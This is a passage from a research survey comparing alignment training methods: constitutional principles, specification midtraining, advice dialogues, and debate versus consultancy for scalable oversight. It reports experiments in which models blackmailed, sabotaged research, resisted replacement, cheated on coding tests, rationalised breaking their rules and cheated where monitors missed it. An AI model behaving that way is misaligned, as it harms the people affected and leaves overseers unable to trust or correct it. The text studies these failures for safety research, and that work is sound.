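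4. Use the same algorithm, tuning budget and seeds. DPO is convenient here because it removes the reward model as a possible source of differences.
5. Recruit new raters for the final test and fix their instructions before training begins. Report attack success, wrongful refusals and answer length as well as win rates.
6. Decide in advance what counts as a match. For example, the whole 95% interval for the win rate might have to lie between 45% and 55%. If the methods are truly equal, about 1,050 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

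An extra arm could test the effect of noise. The researcher would randomly reverse some of the AI labels until they matched a trusted set only as often as the human labels did. If the AI arm then lost its lead, its main advantage had been consistency.

The human labels would be affordable. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, so three votes on each of 5,000 pairs would cost about $10,000 for the human arm and $900 for the AI arm.

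### Changing the principles

The effect of changing the principles is easier to isolate, because the same AI model can relabel the same pairs of answers. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using questions meant to reveal five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They trained one reward model on labels based on principles written for each trait, and another on the same questions and answers labeled using nine broad principles about what is good for humanity.

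The specific principles worked slightly better on tests of nine related traits. The broad ones came close on some traits, but on questions about an AI's self-identity they picked the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The broad principles were effective on these traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. But they did better on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was more harmless, so narrow rules seem to be more precise on their own topics but cover less.

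These tests mostly measure whether a reward model scores "no" above "yes" when a statement expresses a risky wish, so they provide little evidence about behaviour. Kundu and colleagues also trained a policy using the broad principles, and crowdworkers found it almost as helpful and harmless as a standard constitutional model. The two models differed in their training questions as well as their principles.

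*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared principles from the public with Anthropic's own. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 95% of one group and 40% of the other supported would score 0.38. To enter the constitution, a statement had to score above about 0.72, the score that roughly 85% support in each group would give.

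About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds.

| Measure | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
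| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The model trained on Anthropic's principles had a small advantage on harmlessness of 22 Elo points, which means an expected win rate of 53%. The paper describes this difference as just significant, although its abstract calls the two models equivalent on harmlessness. The public model's answers matched the views of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.

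Of these studies, this one best isolates the effect of changing the principles, but it used only one training run per constitution, so it can't distinguish small effects from chance. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure whether each model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle.

Judging an answer against a list of principles normally produces a single score, which hides why the answer scored badly. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) kept separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, based on an AI judge's answers to 167 questions. The basic reward is the average of the three scores or the harmlessness score, whichever is lower. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness averages 0.43 but gets a reward of −0.5, so a high helpfulness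 score can't offset a low harmlessness score.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had lost its safety training, and compared it with DPO.

| Training | Attack success, six standard tests | Attack success, HarmBench jailbreaks | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |

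The low rate of wrongful refusals is promising, but it comes from only 200 prompts, and the experiment doesn't show that separate scores caused it. The DPO model learned to prefer a safety-trained Llama's answers to the unsafe model's, without using the 167 questions. The QA-LIGN model also had extra training in revising its drafts, and the safety tests scored only its revised answers. A fair control would use the same judge, principles and algorithm, but ask for one overall score. Comparing the methods by training steps is misleading because each QA-LIGN step needs 13,360 calls to the judge, by the paper's formula.

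### Whose judgement the human labels represent

Many of these experiments use human judgement to evaluate the results, even when they remove it from training. Critics can object that human judgement is itself a disputed standard. Raters disagree with one another, favour long answers and are often a small paid group. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that even trained annotators often couldn't say with confidence which answer was better. On this view, matching RLHF is a weak test, and beating it may only mean pleasing a different set of raters.

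The best reply is that raters can serve as a standard once researchers define the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the wider population.

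Each role calls for different checks. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can label a sample themselves and treat disagreement as error. Raters who provide evidence about facts need expertise. If they provide evidence about a community's views, they need to be a representative sample, with a record of how their opinions divide. Raters with authority also have to be representative, and the designers have to accept even the verdicts they disagree with. High agreement among raters with authority is not a sign of quality, because the population may really be divided.

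Anthropic's final raters in 2022 applied the company's new standard for refusals, so their votes mostly reflected the designers' judgement. The votes show that the constitutional model fitted the designers' aims better, which was reasonable to test, but not that the public would prefer its values.

An AI labeller can do some of this work. It can extend the designers' judgement if it agrees with their labels, and it can supply evidence if someone has checked it against experts or surveys. According to Coyne, authority comes partly from being a representative sample of the population, so an AI labeller could predict people's votes perfectly and still lack that authority. The labeller also has to interpret the principles, and Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

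Collective Constitutional AI lets the public help choose the principles, which the AI then applies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses the objection, since a statement needs support in both opinion groups to be included. But a minority within either group can still be outvoted, and statements that divide the groups are left out. The constitution therefore gives the least guidance on the questions where people disagree most, so a test of the model on those questions should report each group's ratings separately.

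## Comparing ways of teaching a written specification

A written specification describes how a model should behave, but the developer still has to choose a way to teach it. One option is to show the model examples of good behaviour. No set of examples covers every situation, though, and a model can copy all of them correctly and still learn the wrong lesson. Developers therefore need to compare methods on held-out cases, because two methods that do equally well on familiar cases can differ widely on unfamiliar ones.

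### Four ways to teach the same text

The simplest method is SFT on demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant follows the specification. The specification shapes the answers, but its text need not appear in the training data.

A second method also trains the model on the reasoning behind each answer. Its best-known version is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The developer gives a model the specification with each prompt and tells it to consider the specification while reasoning. The developer keeps the answers whose reasoning fits the specification, deletes the specification from the prompts, and trains the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The model therefore has to learn to recall the relevant rules without seeing them in the prompt. The full method then adds reinforcement learning.

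In advice-giving dialogues, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only advises. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a power grid's security architect asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and explains what the operators should settle first. It has no tools in this conversation and no goal of its own to protect.

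The fourth method trains the model on synthetic documents before it learns to chat. These blog posts, reports and stories discuss the specification or portray an AI following it. Developers often call this stage midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. They usually then fine-tune the model on ordinary demonstrations.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which the documents changed how models generalised from the same fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before fine-tuning, one copy trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that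 explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

The documents might have had this effect without the chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked by repeating the experiment on six models, with extra copies that never trained on the cheese chats. If T is the rate at which a model expresses the value, the added effect of combining the two is

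T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

If the rates are 70%, 45%, 50% and 40% in that order, the combination adds 15 points beyond the two separate effects. Across the six models and two values, this extra gain was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed a gain of 16 points for American values and none for affordability. Documents can change what a model learns from demonstrations, but they did not do so reliably in this experiment.

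### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues compared demonstrations with advice-giving dialogues as ways to reduce misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs in test scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers attribute this to its safety training data, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools.

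The researchers began by training on cases like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept transcripts where the assistant behaved well.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour | 30M | 15% |
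| Cases like the test, good behaviour with better reasons | about 30M | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85M | about 1% |
| Advice-giving dialogues | 3M | about 1% |
| Advice-giving dialogues, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

To get better reasons, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while generating the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant turned down the unethical option in both versions of the data, so the better result came from how it explained its choice. The 3% figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it comes from the best of eight sets of instructions tried on the same tests.

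Models trained on the 85M-token set and on the advice set, which was 28 times smaller, performed about equally well on the scenario tests. In Anthropic's automated audit, however, the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on cases like those in the scenario tests brought no such improvement.

Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases similar to the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

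The improvement from the advice data depended on the last step of its pipeline as well as on the advice format. In that step, Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to its starting level. Omitting an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

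The test-like cases did not go through this rewriting, so the two datasets differ in answer quality as well as in the situations they describe. A cleaner comparison would rewrite both sets of answers the same way and match the number of tokens. Rewritten answers to test-like cases might then improve the audit score too, or they might improve only the scenario score. The second result would be much stronger support for training on unfamiliar situations.

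The scenario tests were also less independent of the advice data than they look. The scenarios were unlike the training data, but the researchers chose their method partly by trying many datasets against them. The pipeline that produced the advice data also began with a summary of the worrying behaviour, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The audit deserves more weight because it covers many kinds of behaviour that the dataset did not target.

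### Adding documents before demonstrations

Training on documents can also improve behaviour that the documents never mention. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a large set of texts about the constitution, with added stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail scenario. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers don't know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any AI character who was kind would have worked as well.

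Li and colleagues compared documents with demonstrations more directly. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the test, each model managed a company's email, came across information that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do harm to prevent that.

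Baines and colleagues later ran the same test on the trained models Li and colleagues had released. The table shows the percentage of runs with misbehaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, re-measured | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

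Adding documents helps Qwen2.5 by a large and reproducible margin. When Baines and colleagues retrained that model, they got 6% with the documents and 44% without. On Qwen3, the gap was 7 points in the original results but about 3 when it was re-measured, so most of the evidence for the method comes from Qwen2.5.

The baseline also covers only the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. Its scores of 48% and 14% show what demonstrations with reasoning achieved here, but they are weak evidence about the full method, which adds reinforcement learning. A developer choosing between the full methods would have to run the reinforcement learning stage too.

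The arm with documents received 41M more tokens of training, which could be an advantage. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, adding documents gave results that would otherwise have taken about 40 times as many demonstrations. On Qwen3, with reasoning included, the figure was about 10 times, and both methods came close to zero misbehaviour with the largest sets of demonstrations. The gap closed there partly because the test had become too easy, so it remains unclear whether documents still help a model with abundant fine-tuning data. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run, while the main results average four runs.

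On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning did better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This smaller finding may matter to developers who monitor a model's written reasoning and prefer not to train on it.

Baines and colleagues also built a stricter test of whether documents teach rules that the demonstrations leave out. In a fictional port, the model assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter of seven clauses or by the lowest price. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the demonstrations required only five. GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents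 and left only descriptions. The more ambitious hopes for this method depend on teaching behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, so these results are a problem for them.

### Whether the reasons behind rules help

The case for documents and for better-explained answers rests partly on the idea that a model taught the reasons for a rule will apply it better in new situations. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications that shared five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Without the matched length, explanations might have helped only by giving the model more to learn from.

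Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. The clearest difference was in how often models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5 the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The resulting models behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability.

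These results conflict less than they seem to. "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a weak reason for avoiding harm, whereas Li and colleagues explained the actual purpose of each rule. Khursheed and colleagues also used a smaller model and trained it only once per constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. It is reasonable to expect good explanations to help models interpret rules, but poor ones may not.

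### What later training can undo

Models usually go through further training after they are taught a specification. Kutasov and colleagues continued training several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the versions that had learned the constitution kept their advantage. That is encouraging, but the rewards were for behaviour consistent with the constitution. Rewards for completing tasks may not be, and a flawed reward can favour behaviour that the specification forbids.

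In a harder test, Khursheed and colleagues taught each constitution through documents, then demonstrations with reasoning, then reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. They then used two further kinds of reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking. One rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and the other used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating.

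The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of the rewritten harmful requests to 82% within 60 training steps. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and caught up by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but they still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was about as slow, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

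Cheating spread in a similar way. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing the tests, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution learned to cheat too. However, they cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with exploitable grading.

The side effects make the character training look less safe than those cheating rates suggest. When the trained models answered harmful requests, their reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv is only a small weapon. These excuses could help a monitor that reads the reasoning. But on one set of software tasks, three AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because the trained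 models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

Other effects were mixed. Training to answer the disguised requests made every model take harmful actions more often in agent scenarios. It also made the original model lie more, but barely increased lying in the others. The learned preference for American companies often faded even under ordinary reinforcement learning, but the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. Even before training rewarded any rule-breaking, two of the three character-trained models behaved somewhat worse than the original in the agent scenarios. They had learned their constitution's preferences almost perfectly, so success on those preferences would have been a poor guide to their behavior in these scenarios.

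The rewards in this study were deliberately extreme. Half of each batch in the first experiment contained the disguised requests, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating. Baines and colleagues used a much smaller share of conflicting data. For the fictional port, they trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190M tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced that rate to 13%.

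Ordinary questions would not have revealed the change, because both versions of the model answered questions about the charter about equally well and, when asked, favored rules over profit at similar rates. Testing whether a model can recite or endorse its specification therefore does not measure whether the model follows it.

The same weakness appeared with Li and colleagues' specification on self-preservation. When 2% of the demonstrations violated it, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% did, misbehaviour with the documents returned to the level of the model that had learned neither documents nor demonstrations. So the documents did protect the model, but less than Li and colleagues had reported. Their chart of this test started at about 50% misbehaviour, although another of their charts gave 5% for the same recipe. The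 higher starting point left much less room for misbehaviour to rise.

### Few scenarios and interested testers

The most favourable results come from people connected with the methods. Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's methods on Anthropic's models, and Li and colleagues worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme with three of the same researchers. The results may still be right, and the largest held up in an independent check. But developers choose which scenarios to try and when to stop improving a dataset, and both choices tend to favour their own method.

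The small number of scenarios is a separate problem. Thousands of runs can measure the misbehaviour rate in three scenarios very precisely without showing how the model would behave in a fourth. Suppose a method lowers the rate by 10, 20 and 30 points in three scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the average improvement is −5 to 45 points, even with unlimited runs of each. With 12 scenarios and the same average and spread, the interval is 14 to 26 points.

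OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) shows why the choice of scenarios matters as much as their number. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340M tokens of documents about AIs behaving well in fictional dilemmas. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

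On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, which were at least as high as the third copy's. On agent tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. The documents did not teach a specification, so the result doesn't refute the methods above, but it shows that a method can pass a test close to its training data and still have no measurable effect on agents. The chat results also suggest that merely raising the subject of AI misconduct can improve a score, regardless of how the stories end.

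Evidence from within the companies is mixed. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data. But in December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but it still carries weight because it comes from inside Anthropic and runs against the company's interest in showing that its training works.

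### Choosing held-out tests in advance

A developer can avoid many of these problems by fixing the tests before creating any training data.

1. Write down how far the training should reach. A useful range runs from new cases like the training data, through the same principles in a different setting, to agent tasks that never mention them. Name one of the distant tests as the main measurement, and the smallest improvement that would matter.
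2. Leave some principles out of the demonstrations. If the documents cover ten principles and the demonstrations seven, the other three show whether the model learned anything beyond the examples.
3. Ask someone who will not build the training data to write the distant scenarios. Aim for a dozen or more situations that differ in substance, because changing the names in one scenario does not make a new one.
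4. Try the scenarios on the untrained model. It should misbehave often enough to leave room for improvement. Baines and colleagues had to redesign an early version of their port because the charter did not settle every case, and the models fell back on the cheapest crew.
5. Divide the scenarios at random. Use one part to choose among datasets and settings, and keep the other unopened until those choices are final.
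6. Search the training data for overlap with the final tests, including in the instructions that generated it. A dataset written to fix blackmail is not independent of a blackmail test, even if the word never appears.
7. Train separate copies on the documents alone, the demonstrations alone, both and neither. Give the copies without specification documents the same amount of unrelated text. A further copy could train on documents about the same subject that promote different values, to check whether the subject alone improves the score.
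8. Decide what counts as following a principle. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, models solved more programming problems designed around certain rules of an invented language, but almost always by working around those rules.
9. Run the final tests after the last stage of training, and again on a copy whose demonstrations include a small share that violate the specification. Report every result, including those from tests that the method failed.

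If the budget allows only some of this, the unopened tests should take priority over a larger training set.

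## Comparing debate with a single adviser before a weaker judge

Comparisons of training methods rely on a judge who can tell good answers from bad ones. Judging gets harder as models take on work their supervisors can't check, such as a long scientific report. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and one proposed solution is a debate between two strong models before a weaker judge.

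Researchers usually test debate before training anything. They prompt strong models to argue about questions with known answers and ask a weaker judge to decide. They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Much of the disagreement about whether debate works comes from how researchers set up these baselines.

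### Assigned and freely chosen answers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF, in which a person rates a model's answer without anyone arguing against it. In the original version, researchers assign the consultant the right answer to argue for half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing.

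In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it thinks is correct. Strong models are usually right, so a gullible judge does well. Let q be the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the right answer, a the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If the adviser is assigned the right answer half the time (q = 0.5), the judge's accuracy is 57.5%. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, accuracy rises to 83%, even though the judge still accepts 80% of wrong answers. A debate in which the judge picks the right side 75% of the time would be 17.5 points more accurate than the first baseline and 8 points less accurate than the second.

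Assigning the adviser an answer to defend tests how well the judge copes with an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Letting the adviser choose its answer is closer to how people use models today, but the judge's accuracy then partly reflects what the adviser knows.

### From hidden texts to visible questions

Michael and colleagues hired human debaters, who could quote verified passages, to argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in those consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

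In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. The debate and single-adviser protocols both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit, so debate could not do better just by giving the judge more to read.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
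| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of an argument and keeping the most convincing. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is encouraging for debate, since training would probably make models more persuasive too.

However, Michael said in his talk that the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. When the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, such a judge can't score above 60%, even if every answer it rejects is wrong. The gap between debate and consultancy was 22 points for AI judges but only 10 for people, so the AI judge's tendency to accept the consultant's answer probably explains some of the larger gap.

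The judges also could not read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by showing them the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Its nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images.

With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on every task. When no text was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. One weak judge, GPT-3.5, improved slightly with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better without it. When an article was hidden from the judge, giving the judge the article worked better than debate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and that strong evidence for debate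 would have to include a clear win over the judge alone.

The paper also compared open debate with open consultancy, using only the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. Judges did slightly worse after debate than after consultancy when the model's choice was correct, but much better when it was wrong. The small loss in accuracy on correct choices may be worth accepting in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

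### A critic who can agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both sides choose their position. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then labels the solution right or wrong. The tasks were programming contests, mathematics problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In "critique only", the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening statement, but no rebuttals. In "answer only", the judge sees the solution without any arguments.

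| Task | Debaters / judge | Full debate | Critique only | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
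| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on maths and code, and gpt-oss on maths. The smaller Qwen pair showed no reliable gain on either task. Rebuttals raised the score in four rows, by at most 0.02, and lowered it in the other four. A developer who only wants a label for each answer can therefore stop after one critique.

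Debate beats the answer-only baseline by about 0.05 or more in only four rows. On maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 when it also had the proposer's defence of it, and 0.746 with debate. Debate therefore regained nearly all of the score lost to one-sided argument, but did not improve on giving the judge the solution alone.

The team's preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, covers the code and logic pairs and proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The two conditions fit the results, though five pairs of models are too few to establish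 a rule.

The preprint also shows how much the gap depends on the judge and its prompt. For the larger Qwen pair on code, replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model cut debate's lead from 0.140 to 0.033. Keeping the original judge but simplifying its prompt cut the lead to 0.073. Among other warnings, the original prompt had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Both changes raised the consultancy score and barely affected the debate score, so about half of the original lead came from a prompt that put consultancy at a disadvantage. Extra computation is less likely to explain debate's lead, because adding a second independent consultant did not significantly help this pair and made the smaller Qwen pair worse.

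### What macro-F1 rewards

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judge had learned nothing. To see why, take one class of answers, such as the right ones. Its F1 is

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false inclusions + misses).

Hits are answers the judge correctly puts in the class, false inclusions are answers it wrongly puts there, and misses are answers it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and for wrong answers.

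Two other useful measures are Youden's J and the Matthews correlation. J is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, or a − b in the notation above. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, with each coded as 0 or 1. Both are zero for a judge who guesses, but only the Matthews correlation depends on the share of answers that are right.

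The table applies all four measures to three imaginary judges in a test where 60.8% of the answers are right.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 60.8% | 0.378 | 0 | Undefined, usually recorded as 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50.0% | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 78.2% | 0.759 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

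For the judge who always agrees, the F1 for right answers is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608, or 0.756, and the F1 for wrong answers is zero, so the average, macro-F1, is 0.378. Neither this judge nor the coin-flipper can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the judge who always agrees has higher accuracy and the coin-flipper has higher macro-F1. Only in the last two columns do they score the same.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 to avoid rewarding blind agreement. They gave the 60.8% case as a description of their Opus judge after consultancy, but that judge scored 0.615, so the description can't be accurate. The case is better read as an illustration.

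Michael was concerned about the reverse bias. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, and macro-F1 is lower when verdicts are lopsided. He compared a judge who accepts answers at random half the time with one who accepts them at random 90% of the time, and gave their scores as 0.5 and 0.18. If half the answers are right, the second judge's macro-F1 is about 0.40, so the bias does favour debate, but by less than he suggested.

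In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real judges did. On code with the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges accepting at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, whereas the real judge's scores differed by 0.141. They also reported that debate's advantage on Youden's J was significant in all five rows where it had beaten consultancy.

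That answers the objection about whether the effect is real, but its measured size still depends on the metric. Debate raised the accuracy of the judge in the larger Qwen pair by 7.6 points on code. It raised that judge's macro-F1 by 0.155 on maths, but its accuracy there by only 2.5 points. A report should therefore give the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, along with the share of answers that were right, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

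### Whether a friendly critic is a debate

Michael also objected that the experiment did not test adversarial debate. To him, a critic free to agree with the proposer looked like a "scaffolded grader", a single grading system built from several model calls. Researchers working on scalable oversight need to know what happens when a model tries to mislead the judge.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They argued that forcing a model to defend a false answer makes consultancy artificially weak, and that their version is a mixed game, in which the players may share an interest. In their proposed training scheme, the players gain or lose reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. They plan to train models on this game and on the zero-sum version.

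Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. A developer who wants better labels from mostly honest models can use the result now. The result gives much less reason to trust a weak judge with a deceptive model, since the critic had no incentive to deceive.

The judge's own contribution is also in doubt. In the larger Qwen pair, it judged 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Cases that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. According to the preprint, however, the same judge checked almost every time. Scoring the critic's verdict without any judge would be a useful extra baseline. If the critic does just as well alone, the weaker judge adds no accuracy, and the only reason to keep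 it is that people trust it more.

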